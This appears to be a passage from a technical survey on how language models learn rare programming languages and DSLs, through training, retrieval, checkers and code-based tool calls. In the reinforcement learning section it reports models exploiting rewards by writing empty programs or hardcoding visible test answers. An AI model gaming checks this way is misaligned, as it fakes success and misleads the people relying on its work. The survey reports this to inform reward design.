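SPEAC let language models write programs in UCLID5, a language they could not otherwise use, but many of the programs were still wrong. The weaker model's programs passed the compiler's checks more often than GPT-4 Turbo's, but fewer of them were good. In the finished traffic light model, the light controls whether a pedestrian is present, which should depend on the outside world. The program declares the pedestrian's presence with `var` when it should use `input`. Both are valid UCLID5, so neither the solver nor the compiler could detect the mistake.

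The researchers did not test writing Python and the automatic repairs separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain. Both models are also several generations old. GPT-5 later learned to write Idris from compiler messages, so error messages alone might now work better for UCLID5 too.

The intermediate language can also be a small DSL, rather than Python. In *Code Generation for Niche Programming Languages with Large Language Models*, Kogler, Chen and Wallner (2025) designed DSLs that contained only what one application needed. A model wrote code in these DSLs, which was then translated into MiniZinc, a language for constraints, or into a language for testing railway equipment. The model performed better in both cases, which suggests that an intermediate language can help by being small as well as by being familiar. Kogler and colleagues caution that the results may not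 carry over to other applications.

### What the approach requires

A translator is practical only if it covers a limited part of the host language. *CodePivot* (2026) points out that translating arbitrary programs well is still difficult after decades of research. For many DSLs it is impossible, because they can't express most of what Python can. A Python program that downloads a web page, for example, can't be translated into a sequence of `SEND` and `MOVE` commands. SPEAC deals with this by accepting only one style of Python class. The designer of a new action language can go further and make the language a Python or TypeScript library from the start.

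An agent with a narrow action language often has no way to run a generator. If the office assistant can output only `SEND` and `MOVE` commands, it can't execute the Python loop that would write them. Giving it a Python interpreter would bring back the risk that the narrow language was meant to remove. A translator like SPEAC's avoids this risk because it parses the model's Python but never runs it.

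A builder who wants to allow generators can run them in a sandbox with no access to the network or the user's files. Only the text of the generated commands leaves the sandbox, and it goes through the same grammar and permission checks as commands the model writes directly. The generator can loop over file names and compare dates if the software passes it a list of files. It can't add an operation that the office language lacks, such as deleting a file, and it can't react to the result of a command unless the agent runs the generator again.

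Errors also become harder to trace. An interpreter reports a fault at a position in the generated Brainfuck, and the agent has to work out which line of Python produced it. A fault in a shared routine affects every program that uses it, although one correction fixes all later output. In an action language, the commands may have taken effect before the fault is corrected. If the loop that sends files to Ben contains the wrong list, every command it prints is valid, and the assistant may send dozens of wrong files instead of one.

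## Training a model on the language

Documentation, masks, error messages and generators all leave the model itself unchanged. Training changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each next token is. A trained model can write the language without a manual in every prompt, but someone has to collect the data and pay for the training. There are three main methods:

- Further pre-training continues the model's original training on raw text. The model predicts each next token of existing programs and manuals, so any file in the language is usable.
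- Fine-tuning needs pairs of a request and a correct program, such as "Give Ben the budget" and `SEND budget.xlsx TO ben`. It raises the probability of the program when the model sees the request.
- Reinforcement learning needs requests and an automatic check, but no correct programs. The model writes many programs, a compiler or a set of tests scores them, and the training makes successful programs more likely.

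To save computing power, researchers often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

### Training on public Gleam and MoonBit code

After finding that models almost always failed hard tasks in Gleam and MoonBit, Giagnorio and colleagues used LoRA to train open models on the two languages. They collected code from GitHub and removed files that overlapped with the test problems, which left 18,767 Gleam files and 3,609 MoonBit files. With the official documentation added, they had 28.3 million tokens of Gleam and 13.7 million of MoonBit for further pre-training.

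Much less data was available for fine-tuning, because only functions with a written description could be used as training pairs. That left 3.6 million tokens of Gleam and 0.5 million of MoonBit. The table shows pass@1 in percent for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B.

| Training | Gleam, HumanEval | Gleam, McEval-Hard | MoonBit, HumanEval | MoonBit, McEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 0.4 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
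| Fine-tuning | 24.7 | 3.0 | 34.7 | 10.9 |
| Further pre-training | 33.0 | 12.5 | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| Further pre-training, then weight difference | 56.2 | 26.1 | 50.7 | 32.6 |

Both fine-tuning and further pre-training taught the models the syntax of these languages. Syntax errors caused most of the failures before training, but fewer than 20% of those that remained afterward. Further pre-training worked better than fine-tuning, which Giagnorio and colleagues attribute to the larger amount of data. They did not compare the methods on equal amounts of data, so the method itself may also matter.

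A manual could not replace the training, even when it covered everything the test problems required. A builder could not write such a manual for unknown future tasks. With it in the prompt, the untrained model solved 6.6% of the hard MoonBit tasks and 1.8% of the Gleam ones.

With the best training method, the model did about as well on hard tasks in MoonBit as it did in Haskell (32%) and Racket (33%) without extra training, but still far worse than in Python (71%).

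### Adding instruction-following back

The method in the last row of the table solves a problem that further pre-training creates. Developers often release both a base version of a model, which only continues text, and an instruct version, which has also been trained to respond to requests. Further pre-training on raw code can damage an instruct model's ability to follow instructions, so Giagnorio and colleagues applied it to the base version. The resulting model had learned the language but responded poorly to requests. Repeating the instruction training would be expensive, and developers rarely publish the data for it.

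The researchers therefore took the effect of instruction training from the released models. Let M_b be the base model, M_i the instruct model and M_bk the base model after further pre-training on the new language. The weights of the combined model are

```
M_new = M_bk + (M_i − M_b)
```

The software does this calculation separately for every weight. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.46 in the instruct model and 0.53 after training on MoonBit. The new weight is 0.53 + (0.46 − 0.50) = 0.49, which is the base weight plus the changes from MoonBit training (+0.03) and instruction training (−0.04). The calculation requires no further training and can run on an ordinary processor.

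The two changes usually worked well together, although nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that they will. Across two models, two languages and three problem sets, adding the difference raised pass@1 by 12 points on average. The exception was the smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, which stayed at about 20% on the hard MoonBit tasks. Its syntax errors in MoonBit rose from 545 to 1,863, while its other errors fell.

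Qwen 3 8B still beat a fine-tuned Qwen 3 model four times its size on every problem set in both languages. Some of its improvement may have come from reasoning. The instruct version of Qwen 3 can reason before it answers, and the weight difference probably transferred some of that ability.

The method only works if the developer has released both versions in the same size. Qwen 3 had no public 32-billion-parameter base model, so the researchers had to use the smaller one.

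### Translating tested Python programs

More public code does not always help. In *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023) trained a small StarCoderBase model further on public code in Lua, OCaml and Scheme, Racket's parent language. Scores barely rose, and some fell. The results in Gleam and MoonBit are consistent with this, because StarCoderBase had already seen the public code during its original training, while most of the Gleam and MoonBit code was probably new to Qwen.

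Asking a model to invent its own training examples also failed. When the 15-billion-parameter StarCoderBase wrote five Racket functions, four had bugs. Cassano and colleagues therefore built MultiPL-T, a pipeline that translates Python functions and uses tests to remove the bad translations:

1. Software searches 22.3 million Python functions for those that have a description, pass a type check and use only the standard library.
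2. A model writes tests for these functions. The software runs the tests and keeps the functions for which the passing tests cover at least 90% of the lines, which leaves 133,168.
3. A model makes 50 attempts to translate each function into the rare language, or 100 for OCaml.
4. A conventional program translates the tests, and the software keeps only the translations that pass them.

Most translations can be wrong as long as some are right, because the tests come from Python, which the model knows well. After removing near-duplicates, Cassano and colleagues had between 37,592 (R) and 48,194 (Lua) functions per language. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each language. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval problems.

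| Language | StarCoderBase 15B, before | After | Code Llama 70B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 6.9 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| Racket | 11.8 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 33.1 |
| R | 10.2 | 17.3 | 23.0 | 28.5 |
| Julia | 21.1 | 35.2 | 41.9 | 44.5 |
| Lua | 26.6 | 31.0 | 41.7 | 44.9 |

The 15B model generated all the translations, but training on them also improved the much stronger 70B model. The gains may be slightly inflated because the researchers tested each model after every pass through the data and reported the best score.

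Training on the translated programs had some drawbacks. Two experienced Racket teachers graded the style of a small model's programs at 90% before fine-tuning and 85% after, partly because the fine-tuned model used loops where Racket programmers prefer recursion. All the training examples were single, self-contained functions. On 14 new problems that involved existing types, helper functions or outside libraries, the 15B model's OCaml score fell from 51% to 43% after training, although its Racket score rose from 28% to 41%.

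The pipeline can't start unless the model sometimes produces a correct translation, so Giagnorio and colleagues ruled it out for Gleam and MoonBit. A current agent with a compiler could probably do the translation, since agents can now build large programs in MoonBit.

### Model size and the best method

*Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages: No Silver Bullet* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025) used the MultiPL-T data to compare fine-tuning with better prompts. Each prompt contained two worked examples, two translations from Python, or a list of rules for converting Python into the low-resource language. The table shows pass@1 for three sizes of DeepSeek Coder, with only the best of the three prompts reported in each case.

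| Size | R, plain prompt | R, best prompt | R, fine-tuned | Racket, plain prompt | Racket, best prompt | Racket, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 13.9 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 18.1 |
| 7B | 29.6 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 20.4 | 24.6 | 31.7 |
| 33B | 30.2 | 38.3 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 36.3 | 28.0 |

The smallest model did best with fine-tuning and hardly benefited from longer prompts. The largest model improved with examples in the prompt and got worse with fine-tuning. At 7 billion parameters, the better method depended on the language. The same was true of two Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

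The paper suggests that about 40,000 functions are too few to update a large model's weights usefully. However, when Cassano and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of the same 33B model on their Racket data, its score rose from 23.3% to 36.6%. The 2025 study fine-tuned the instruct version, so the training may have damaged abilities that the model already had, and size may not have been the main problem. This remains a conjecture because the two studies also used different training settings.

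### Reinforcement learning from test results

Reinforcement learning requires no correct programs in the rare language. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) also avoided translating tests. Like Ivanova and colleagues, they used problems in which a program reads and prints plain text, so the same tests work in every language. For example, a program that checks for non-prime numbers reads `10` and prints `True`. Adding a language takes only a short file that specifies how to install and run it.

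For each problem, the model writes 32 programs. A program gets a reward *R* of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The software then calculates how much better or worse each program did than the rest of its group:

```
advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

If two of the 32 programs pass, the mean reward is 0.0625. Each passing program has an advantage of about 3.9, and each failing one about −0.26. Training makes the tokens of the passing programs more likely and those of the failing ones slightly less likely. If all 32 programs fail, they have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

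The model needs an occasional success to begin with, but very few are enough. On the Fortran training problems, Qwen 3 4B succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts before training and 6.6% over the whole training run. The training prompts included advice on common Fortran mistakes, written by another model, which helped Qwen get started.

The trained models attempted 499 programming-contest problems without this advice. Qwen 3 4B improved from 11% to 23% in Lua, 10% to 22% in Julia, 10% to 15% in R, 1% to 7% in OCaml and 0% to 15% in Fortran. Two other models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, did not improve, perhaps because the training problems were too hard for them.

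Training Qwen 3 4B on a stronger model's solutions worked less well than training it on its own attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 12% of the contest problems in Fortran. Qwen solved only 3% after fine-tuning on about 2,000 of Sonnet's solutions, but it did better than Sonnet after training on its own attempts. A larger set of solutions might have narrowed the gap.

Models can learn to exploit a poorly chosen reward. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also gave partial credit for programs that ran but printed the wrong answer, models tended to learn to write empty programs. When the reward depended only on the tests shown in the prompt, models learned to write those tests' answers directly into their programs. Similarly, an office assistant rewarded for every valid command could learn to write `MOVE report.pdf TO drafts` whatever the user asks. Its reward has to depend on whether the command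 did what the user wanted. A single training run can test 150,000 programs, so the assistant would also need a simulated office to practise in.

### Fine-tuning or retrieval for a private language

*A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation* (Bassamzadeh and Methani, 2024) is an early comparison of training and retrieval from Microsoft. The DSL in the study automates workflows, such as posting a message in Teams whenever someone creates a form. It covered about 700 functions, and their names changed constantly.

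The researchers had many workflows from users but no written requests, so they had GPT-4 write a request for each one, which produced 67,000 request-workflow pairs. Writing requests for existing programs suits rare languages because a model can often describe a program that it could not have written.

They used the pairs to fine-tune OpenAI's Codex. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 the 20 most relevant pairs for each request and the definitions of relevant functions. On 1,000 test requests, the workflows from Codex and GPT-4 were equally similar to the correct ones. The workflows from GPT-4 with retrieval failed to parse less often (by 2.7 percentage points), but more often contained invented function names (by 0.9 points) and parameters (by 2.0 points).

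These differences are small, and the two systems used different models, so the results don't show which method is better in general. The similarity score also compared only the sequence of functions, so a workflow that emailed the wrong person could get full marks.

The more useful difference is that when a language gains a new function, a builder using retrieval can add its definition to the search index, while a fine-tuned model needs new examples and more training. Bassamzadeh and Methani expected retrieval to do better with new functions but did not test this. They still had to collect data for retrieval, since its examples came from the same 67,000 pairs.

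### Lean: a rare language with a strict checker

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. This line states and proves that adding zero to a natural number leaves it unchanged:

```
theorem right_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

The claim comes before `:=` and the proof after it. `rfl` means that both sides are equal by definition. If a model uses the same proof for `0 + n = n`, Lean rejects it, because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so this claim needs a proof by induction. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, is small, and programmers have written independent versions to guard against bugs.

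Lean used to look like a typical low-resource language. In April 2025, a participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) wrote that there was not enough Lean data to train models on. The main public library, Mathlib, has over a million lines, according to Lean's website.

Models now write far more than that for a single project. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The same month, agents at the startup Axiom finished translating the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,650 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean.

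Feedback from the checker was essential, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof, and no person could check 17 million lines. But Lean already had its checker when models were much worse at writing proofs, so feedback alone can't explain the progress. Much of it must have come from better models and better ways of running them as agents.

It is unclear how much of the models' improvement comes from training on Lean. De Moura's *Lean* (2026), a talk by the language's chief architect, reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the result correct. The Xena Project's July 2026 post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* reports that OpenAI's model Sol, steered by one person, wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Axiom trained its own models for mathematics, though its chief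 executive told Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, that most other verification startups have not.

These cases suggest that a model doesn't need specialised training to do well in Lean, but it may still need some Lean in its training data. Mathlib is public, so general-purpose models have probably trained on it. To separate the effect of that data from the effect of the checker, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without Lean, each with and without the checker.

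Lean's checker can also improve training, because every proof it accepts is a correct example for the next model and its result can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Most DSLs lack such a strong check. A proof that Lean accepts establishes the stated theorem, while a parser checks only a command's syntax.

Even Lean checks only what is written in Lean. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof OpenAI released for the Navier–Stokes problem differs from the proof in the accompanying paper. The Lean code contains a valid solution, but it doesn't necessarily verify the paper's argument.

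### Forgetting, retraining and closed models

Training on one language can make a model worse at other things, as happened to the instruct models, but Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found no loss in other programming languages after reinforcement learning. Cassano and colleagues suggest mixing translated examples with code written by people, which might keep a model from adapting too closely to one kind of task. A builder can detect such losses by rerunning the tests that the model passed before training.

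A trained model also becomes outdated when the language changes. Giagnorio and colleagues used only MoonBit files from 2025 and Gleam repositories created after the first stable release, to avoid teaching the models old syntax. MoonBit was still changing that year, and gained virtual packages in May. If the designer of the office language renames `SEND` to `SHARE`, a model that relies on a grammar in the prompt needs only an updated grammar. A model trained on thousands of `SEND` commands may keep writing `SEND` even when the prompt specifies `SHARE`, and may need retraining.

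Outsiders can't apply further pre-training or weight arithmetic to closed models, because they don't have the weights. Some providers have offered fine-tuning, but customers can fine-tune only the models that the provider supports. GitHub Copilot, for instance, could not be fine-tuned in the 2025 study, although adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its score in R from 33% to 41%.

A company that wants full control over training must therefore use an open model, which may be weaker than the best closed one. Training an open model can still make sense if the company's code must stay in-house, or if the agent runs so often that including a long manual in every prompt would cost more than training. The office language has no long manual or complicated syntax, so training would save only the few dozen tokens its grammar takes up in the prompt.

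## Agent actions written as JSON calls or as code

A builder can avoid teaching a model a private language by letting the agent act in a notation the model already knows. Most agents either write tool calls, each naming one function and its arguments in JSON, or write short programs that call the same functions.

### One booking in two notations

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest hotel offer in Leeds on 14 December. The agent has three functions, which list the offers, look up the price of one offer, and book it. As tool calls, the task looks like this:

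```
{"name": "list_offers", "arguments": {"city": "Leeds", "date": "2026-12-14"}}
{"name": "get_price", "arguments": {"offer": "A17"}}
{"name": "get_price", "arguments": {"offer": "B02"}}
{"name": "get_price", "arguments": {"offer": "C31"}}
{"name": "book", "arguments": {"offer": "B02"}}
```

The model can't write the second line until it has the result of the first, which contains the offer codes. If it makes one call per turn, it needs five turns for the calls and a sixth to tell the user what it booked. Some interfaces accept several independent calls in one turn, so the model can request all three prices together and finish in four turns.

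In Python, the whole task is one program:

```
offers = list_offers(city="Leeds", date="2026-12-14")
prices = {offer: get_price(offer=offer) for offer in offers}
cheapest = min(prices, key=prices.get)
print(book(offer=cheapest), prices[cheapest])
```

The model writes this program in one turn and reports the result in the next. With 30 offers, an agent that makes one call per turn would need 33 turns, while the program would stay the same.

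Anthropic points out that each ordinary tool call requires a full pass through the model, and that intermediate results accumulate in its context. In the Python version, `min` compares the prices and only the printed line goes back to the model, which never receives the other prices.

A model might do better with the program for either of two reasons. Code may be more familiar, because models have trained on far more of it than on tool calls. Code is also more expressive, with variables, loops and conditions that a single tool call lacks. The difference matters when designing an action language. If familiarity explains the benefit, it may be enough to make single commands look like Python, as in `book(offer="B02")`. But if the benefit comes from expressiveness, the language needs variables and loops, whatever it looks like.

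### Single calls and combined calls

The current interest in code as an action language goes back to CodeAct, an agent design in which every action is a piece of Python. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested familiarity and expressiveness separately on 17 models. In one experiment, each task needed only a single call, so loops and variables were no help. The model wrote the call as Python, as JSON or in a fixed text format. The other experiment had 82 harder tasks, such as planning a trip, which usually required several calls to several tools, and the model could write full Python programs.

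The best model, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, got 83% of the single calls right in JSON and 77% in Python. On the harder tasks, it succeeded 74% of the time in Python, averaging 5.5 turns, and 52% of the time in JSON, averaging 7.6. Python therefore helped GPT-4 only when it could combine calls, which suggests that the advantage came from Python's expressiveness. The limit of ten turns per task may have widened the gap, since an agent that needs more turns is more likely to run out.

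Familiarity mattered more for the open models of the time. Llama 2 70B got 14% of the single calls right in JSON, 36% in Python and 38% in the text format. Plain text worked as well as Python, so the model seems to have had trouble with JSON calls in particular. Wang and colleagues suggest that the developers of closed models had trained them specifically on JSON calls.

### Fourteen models from 2024 to 2026

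In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. They used 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. The model wrote either JSON calls or one Python script, and a task counted as solved only if every required call was correct. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, for nine of the 14 models.

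| Model | JSON calls | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 |

Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well in Python as in JSON. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, scored 20 to 27 points lower in Python. They wrote the two characters `\n` instead of a real line break, so every script longer than one line failed. Because of these three models, the overall average was slightly lower for Python (77.0%) than for JSON (78.6%). Without them, it was 82% for Python and 78% for JSON.

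The line-break error may occur because the agent still has to send its script through a JSON tool call. JSON writes a line break inside a string as `\n`, and a model that applies this rule twice produces this error. Patel and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

They conclude that newer generations of models handle code better, but GPT-5.4 mini had the problem while the older GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano did not. Part of code's advantage over JSON in newer OpenAI models comes from lower JSON scores. GPT-5.6 Sol did only about as well in Python as GPT-4o did in JSON. Each score has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so the small differences between notations in the Claude models could be due to chance.

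These tests also provide newer evidence on familiarity. Current models seem to write Python and JSON about equally well when the task is one simple call. On simple requests written for the benchmark, the models averaged 89.5% in Python and 86.1% in JSON. On simple requests from real users, they averaged 76.3% in Python and 76.6% in JSON.

Patel and colleagues ran three further tests, each with only 31 to 52 tasks per condition:

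- **Chains of calls.** On tasks with 2 to 20 linked calls, six models did better in Python, seven did better in JSON and one did equally well in both. Patel and colleagues report that Python had an advantage of 19 points in chains of 12 or more calls.
- **Parallel calls.** On tasks with 7 to 48 independent calls, ten models made every call in both notations. GPT-5 improved from 72% in JSON to 97% in Python. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 5 made all the required JSON calls up to 70, but never managed 100. It had no trouble with 100 in Python, and GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 in JSON too.
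- **Long context.** When the prompt described 128 functions instead of only the relevant ones, the average fell from 84% to 81% in JSON and rose from 73% to 78% in Python. The paper presents this as a sign that code is robust, but JSON still had the higher average.

The main benefit of variables is that a real agent can use them to pass one function's result to the next call. The chain test leaves this out because the benchmark's functions only return their own arguments. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. Its script called the circumference function, discarded the result and calculated `2 * math.pi * 7` itself.

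### Running out of steps

Expressiveness should matter most in long tasks where the calls return real data. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, found strong evidence of this while producing training data. GLM-5.1 carried out thousands of made-up tasks in simulated apps, such as removing every item over $20 from a shopping cart, with up to 50 steps per task. It wrote Python in some runs and JSON calls in others.

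The agent reached the step limit in 26% of the 7,979 failed JSON runs, but in only one of the 4,244 failed Python runs. The JSON format allowed one call per step and no calculation between calls, so the agent had to go through each list item by item and keep track of the results in its prompt. In one published Python run, the agent removed both expensive items from the cart with a two-line loop.

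Among runs that finished, JSON runs were also wrong more often, with a model acting as judge rejecting 32% of them and 22% of the Python runs. However, the simulator failed in 11% of all Python runs, compared with 5% of all JSON runs, partly because a single program could make more calls than the simulator could handle.

The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the figures don't measure the effect exactly. An interface that accepted several JSON calls per step would also have reduced the number of steps, but only when the calls didn't depend on each other's results.

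### Robots controlled by GPT-6 Astra

Code still has an advantage in much stronger models. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots in 700 tasks, such as putting a pot on a stove. The model called basic operations, including moving an arm, closing a gripper and locating an object, either one at a time as tools or from Python programs. In both cases it had the same operations and a budget of 40 turns, or 100 for the longest tasks.

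GPT-6 Astra completed 63.1% of the tasks with tool calls and 71.7% with Python. On the tasks it completed both ways, Python reduced the average number of turns from 17.0 to 8.7 and the input tokens by 65%. In one task, a single program calculated where to put a bowl, lowered it, released it and checked whether the task was complete. The same steps took four turns with tool calls.

The model completed 96 tasks only with Python and 36 only with tool calls. The tool-calling agent ran out of turns in 52 of those 96 tasks. It failed with turns to spare in the other 44, so saving turns does not explain the whole difference. In some of those 44, the Python agent worked out a solution from geometry. For example, after dropping a pot, it calculated the tilt of the lid and set the pot upright. In others, a learned movement available to both agents happened to work in one run and fail in the other.

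The two interfaces also differed in when they returned images. Each movement made by tool call returned three camera images, while the Python programs returned images only on request. When Si and colleagues gave the tool-calling agent images only on request as well, in one group of 200 tasks, its success rate fell from 83% to 69%, so fewer images alone would not have produced Python's gains. Because the experiment compares two complete interfaces, it can't show how much loops, stored results or the choice of images each contributed.

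Coding agents are a useful contrast because they normally have a shell, which already lets them write loops. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) removed all of the usual tools from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex except one that runs code. Success rates changed by less than 3 percentage points. The cost ranged from 25% lower to 14% higher than with the cheapest alternative, and the increase could have been due to chance. These results would be expected if code helps mainly because it is expressive, since these agents could already write code in the shell.

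### Cloudflare's Code Mode

The internet company Cloudflare brought the idea to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its Code Mode, introduced in September 2025, works in four steps:

1. The software converts the descriptions of the tools into a TypeScript interface.
2. The model reads this interface and writes a program that uses it.
3. The program runs in a sandbox that has no internet access and can reach the outside world only through the tools.
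4. Whatever the program prints goes back to the model.

In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai argue that agents can handle more tools, and more complex ones, when they call them by writing code. They suggest this is because models have seen code from millions of real projects but only a small, artificial set of tool calls. They also argue that a program can pass results from one call to the next without sending them through the model. The post contains no measurements.

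Later evidence supports the argument about passing results. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested three open models on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | JSON calls | Code with return descriptions | Code without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87 | 89 | 66 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 36 | 56 | 16 |

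Code with return descriptions used 70–90% fewer tokens than JSON calls. Some of this saving came from a search function that let the code agent look up the tools it needed, whereas the JSON agent had all 42 tool descriptions in its prompt. When another model selected the tools in advance for both notations, all three models still completed more tasks with code. Rai's tasks came from only 21 templates, and after accounting for this, code's advantage was statistically clear only for Qwen.

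The last column shows a weakness of code. A program uses the result of a call before the model has seen it, so the model must know in advance what the function returns. Suppose `get_price` returns prices as text. Python compares text character by character, so `min` puts "112.00" before "84.00", and the program books the most expensive room without an error message. A model that reads the prices one by one would probably notice which is lowest.

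In Rai's test, a short description of each return value prevented many such failures. Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with JSON calls. Varda and Pai's example TypeScript interface also lacks such descriptions. It describes the arguments in detail but allows the results to be anything.

The evidence for their training-data explanation is much weaker. That explanation fits the Llama 2 results, but in 2024 GPT-4 was already better at single calls in JSON than in code, and the newer models that Patel and colleagues tested were about equally good at both. Developers also train models on far more tool calls than they used to. *Simulate to Generalize* mentions one tool-call dataset with 1.67 billion tokens. None of these comparisons used TypeScript as the action language, so they test the general argument but not Cloudflare's particular choice.

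Cloudflare has since extended the method. Carey's *Code Mode* describes a server that gives agents access to more than 2,500 operations through two tools, one for searching and one for running code. The two tools' descriptions take up about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million if each operation had its own tool. These figures don't measure how often agents succeed. According to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026), code mode is now on by default in its portals, which combine several tool servers.

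### The case for JSON calls

A tool call, like a `SEND` command, is easy to check because its function and arguments are all in the text. In the Python program, the line `book(offer=cheapest)` does not show which hotel the agent will book, because that depends on prices the program has yet to fetch.

Asking the user for permission is simpler with JSON calls for the same reason. The software can ask whether to book offer B02 before the call takes effect. Code Mode can make the same check, because every call from the sandbox passes through supervising software. But the program has to wait for the answer, and if the user refuses, it can only do what the model planned for that case.

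JSON calls also need no sandbox. Nordic APIs' *How Code Mode Builds on MCP for Agent Tooling* notes that builders who let a model run code have to trust the sandbox, debug generated programs and, in regulated industries, perhaps audit them. Running generated code also opens new routes for attackers, so some builders allow only a restricted form of Python.

Step-by-step JSON calls suit some tasks better than code. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, compared the two methods on ten tool servers and found similar quality in most cases. Code was more efficient for calculations, unit conversions and other tasks with a predictable structure. JSON calls sometimes did better when the agent had to read and summarise text from sources such as Wikipedia or Reddit. They also did better on some three-server tasks, where programs failed because the model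 had left out a condition. An agent that makes one call at a time can change its plan when something goes wrong.

The hotel request would be such a task if the user wanted the quietest hotel instead of the cheapest. No simple formula can rank hotels by quietness from their reviews, so the model has to read the reviews before it can choose.

Current models have been trained heavily on JSON calls, which may explain why some recent models lose no accuracy when a prompt asks for JSON, while others do badly when a token mask enforces a less common format. For an agent that usually makes one or two calls per request, writing a program instead would save few turns and add the work of running a sandbox.

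A builder can also combine the two notations. The hotel agent could use a program to list the offers and find the lowest price, but would have to book with a separate JSON call. The task would then take three turns instead of two, and the user could see the hotel and its price before approving the booking.

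## Designing an action language around what models already know

A builder may want an agent to combine several actions in one program without letting it run arbitrary code. One solution is to design a small language that is as familiar to the model as possible.

### The office language as Python and as SQL

The office assistant's `SEND` and `MOVE` commands could become a Python library with two functions:

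```
from typing import Literal

File = Literal["report.pdf", "budget.xlsx"]
Person = Literal["ana", "ben"]
Folder = Literal["archive", "drafts"]

def send(file: File, *, to: Person): ...
def move(file: File, *, to: Folder): ...
```

`Literal` lists the values an argument may take, the asterisk forces the caller to write `to=`, and the three dots replace code that the model doesn't need to see. To send Ben the budget, the model writes `send("budget.xlsx", to="ben")`. A type checker rejects `send("budget.xlsx", to="archive")` because `archive` is not a person. Python ignores these types when it runs a program, so the builder has to run a type checker first or check the values inside the functions.

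This version lets the model reuse what it knows about calling functions, naming arguments and reading function definitions. If the builder allows variables and loops, the model already knows how to write those too. If the builder doesn't allow them, the software can parse each line and accept only calls to `send` and `move`, without running any Python.

An SQL-like version treats the office as two tables:

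```
UPDATE files SET folder = 'archive' WHERE name = 'budget.xlsx';
INSERT INTO outbox (file, person) VALUES ('budget.xlsx', 'ben');
```

The `UPDATE` line moves the budget to the archive, and the `INSERT` line sends it to Ben. The model can reuse SQL's way of selecting rows. If the `files` table has a `changed` column, `WHERE changed < '2026-12-01'` selects every file last changed before that date at once, which the original language cannot express. But nothing in SQL suggests that adding a row sends an email, so the prompt has to explain this.

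With either notation, a model may use features of the familiar language that the designer hasn't included. It may write a `JOIN` in the SQL version, or use a wildcard, as in `mv *.pdf archive/`, in a version that borrows the shell's `mv budget.xlsx archive/`. The designer can support the most likely of these forms and reject the others with a clear message.

To find out which forms a model is likely to use, a designer can prompt it to write programs for a nonexistent library, as Mora and colleagues did for UCLID5.

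### Replacing older DSLs with Python

Early controlled evidence for borrowing a familiar language comes from semantic parsing, the task of turning a request in ordinary language into a program. Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing*, took three test sets, each with its own DSL, and built a Python version of each. SMCalFlow contains requests to a calendar assistant, Overnight contains questions about people in a social network, and GeoQuery is the set of geography questions from the grammar prompting experiments. One GeoQuery question asks for the height of the highest point in the largest state. The original DSL and Python express it like this:

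```
answer(elevation_1(highest(place(loc_2(largest(state(all)))))))

biggest = max(geo_model.states, key=lambda s: s.size)
return biggest.high_point.elevation
```

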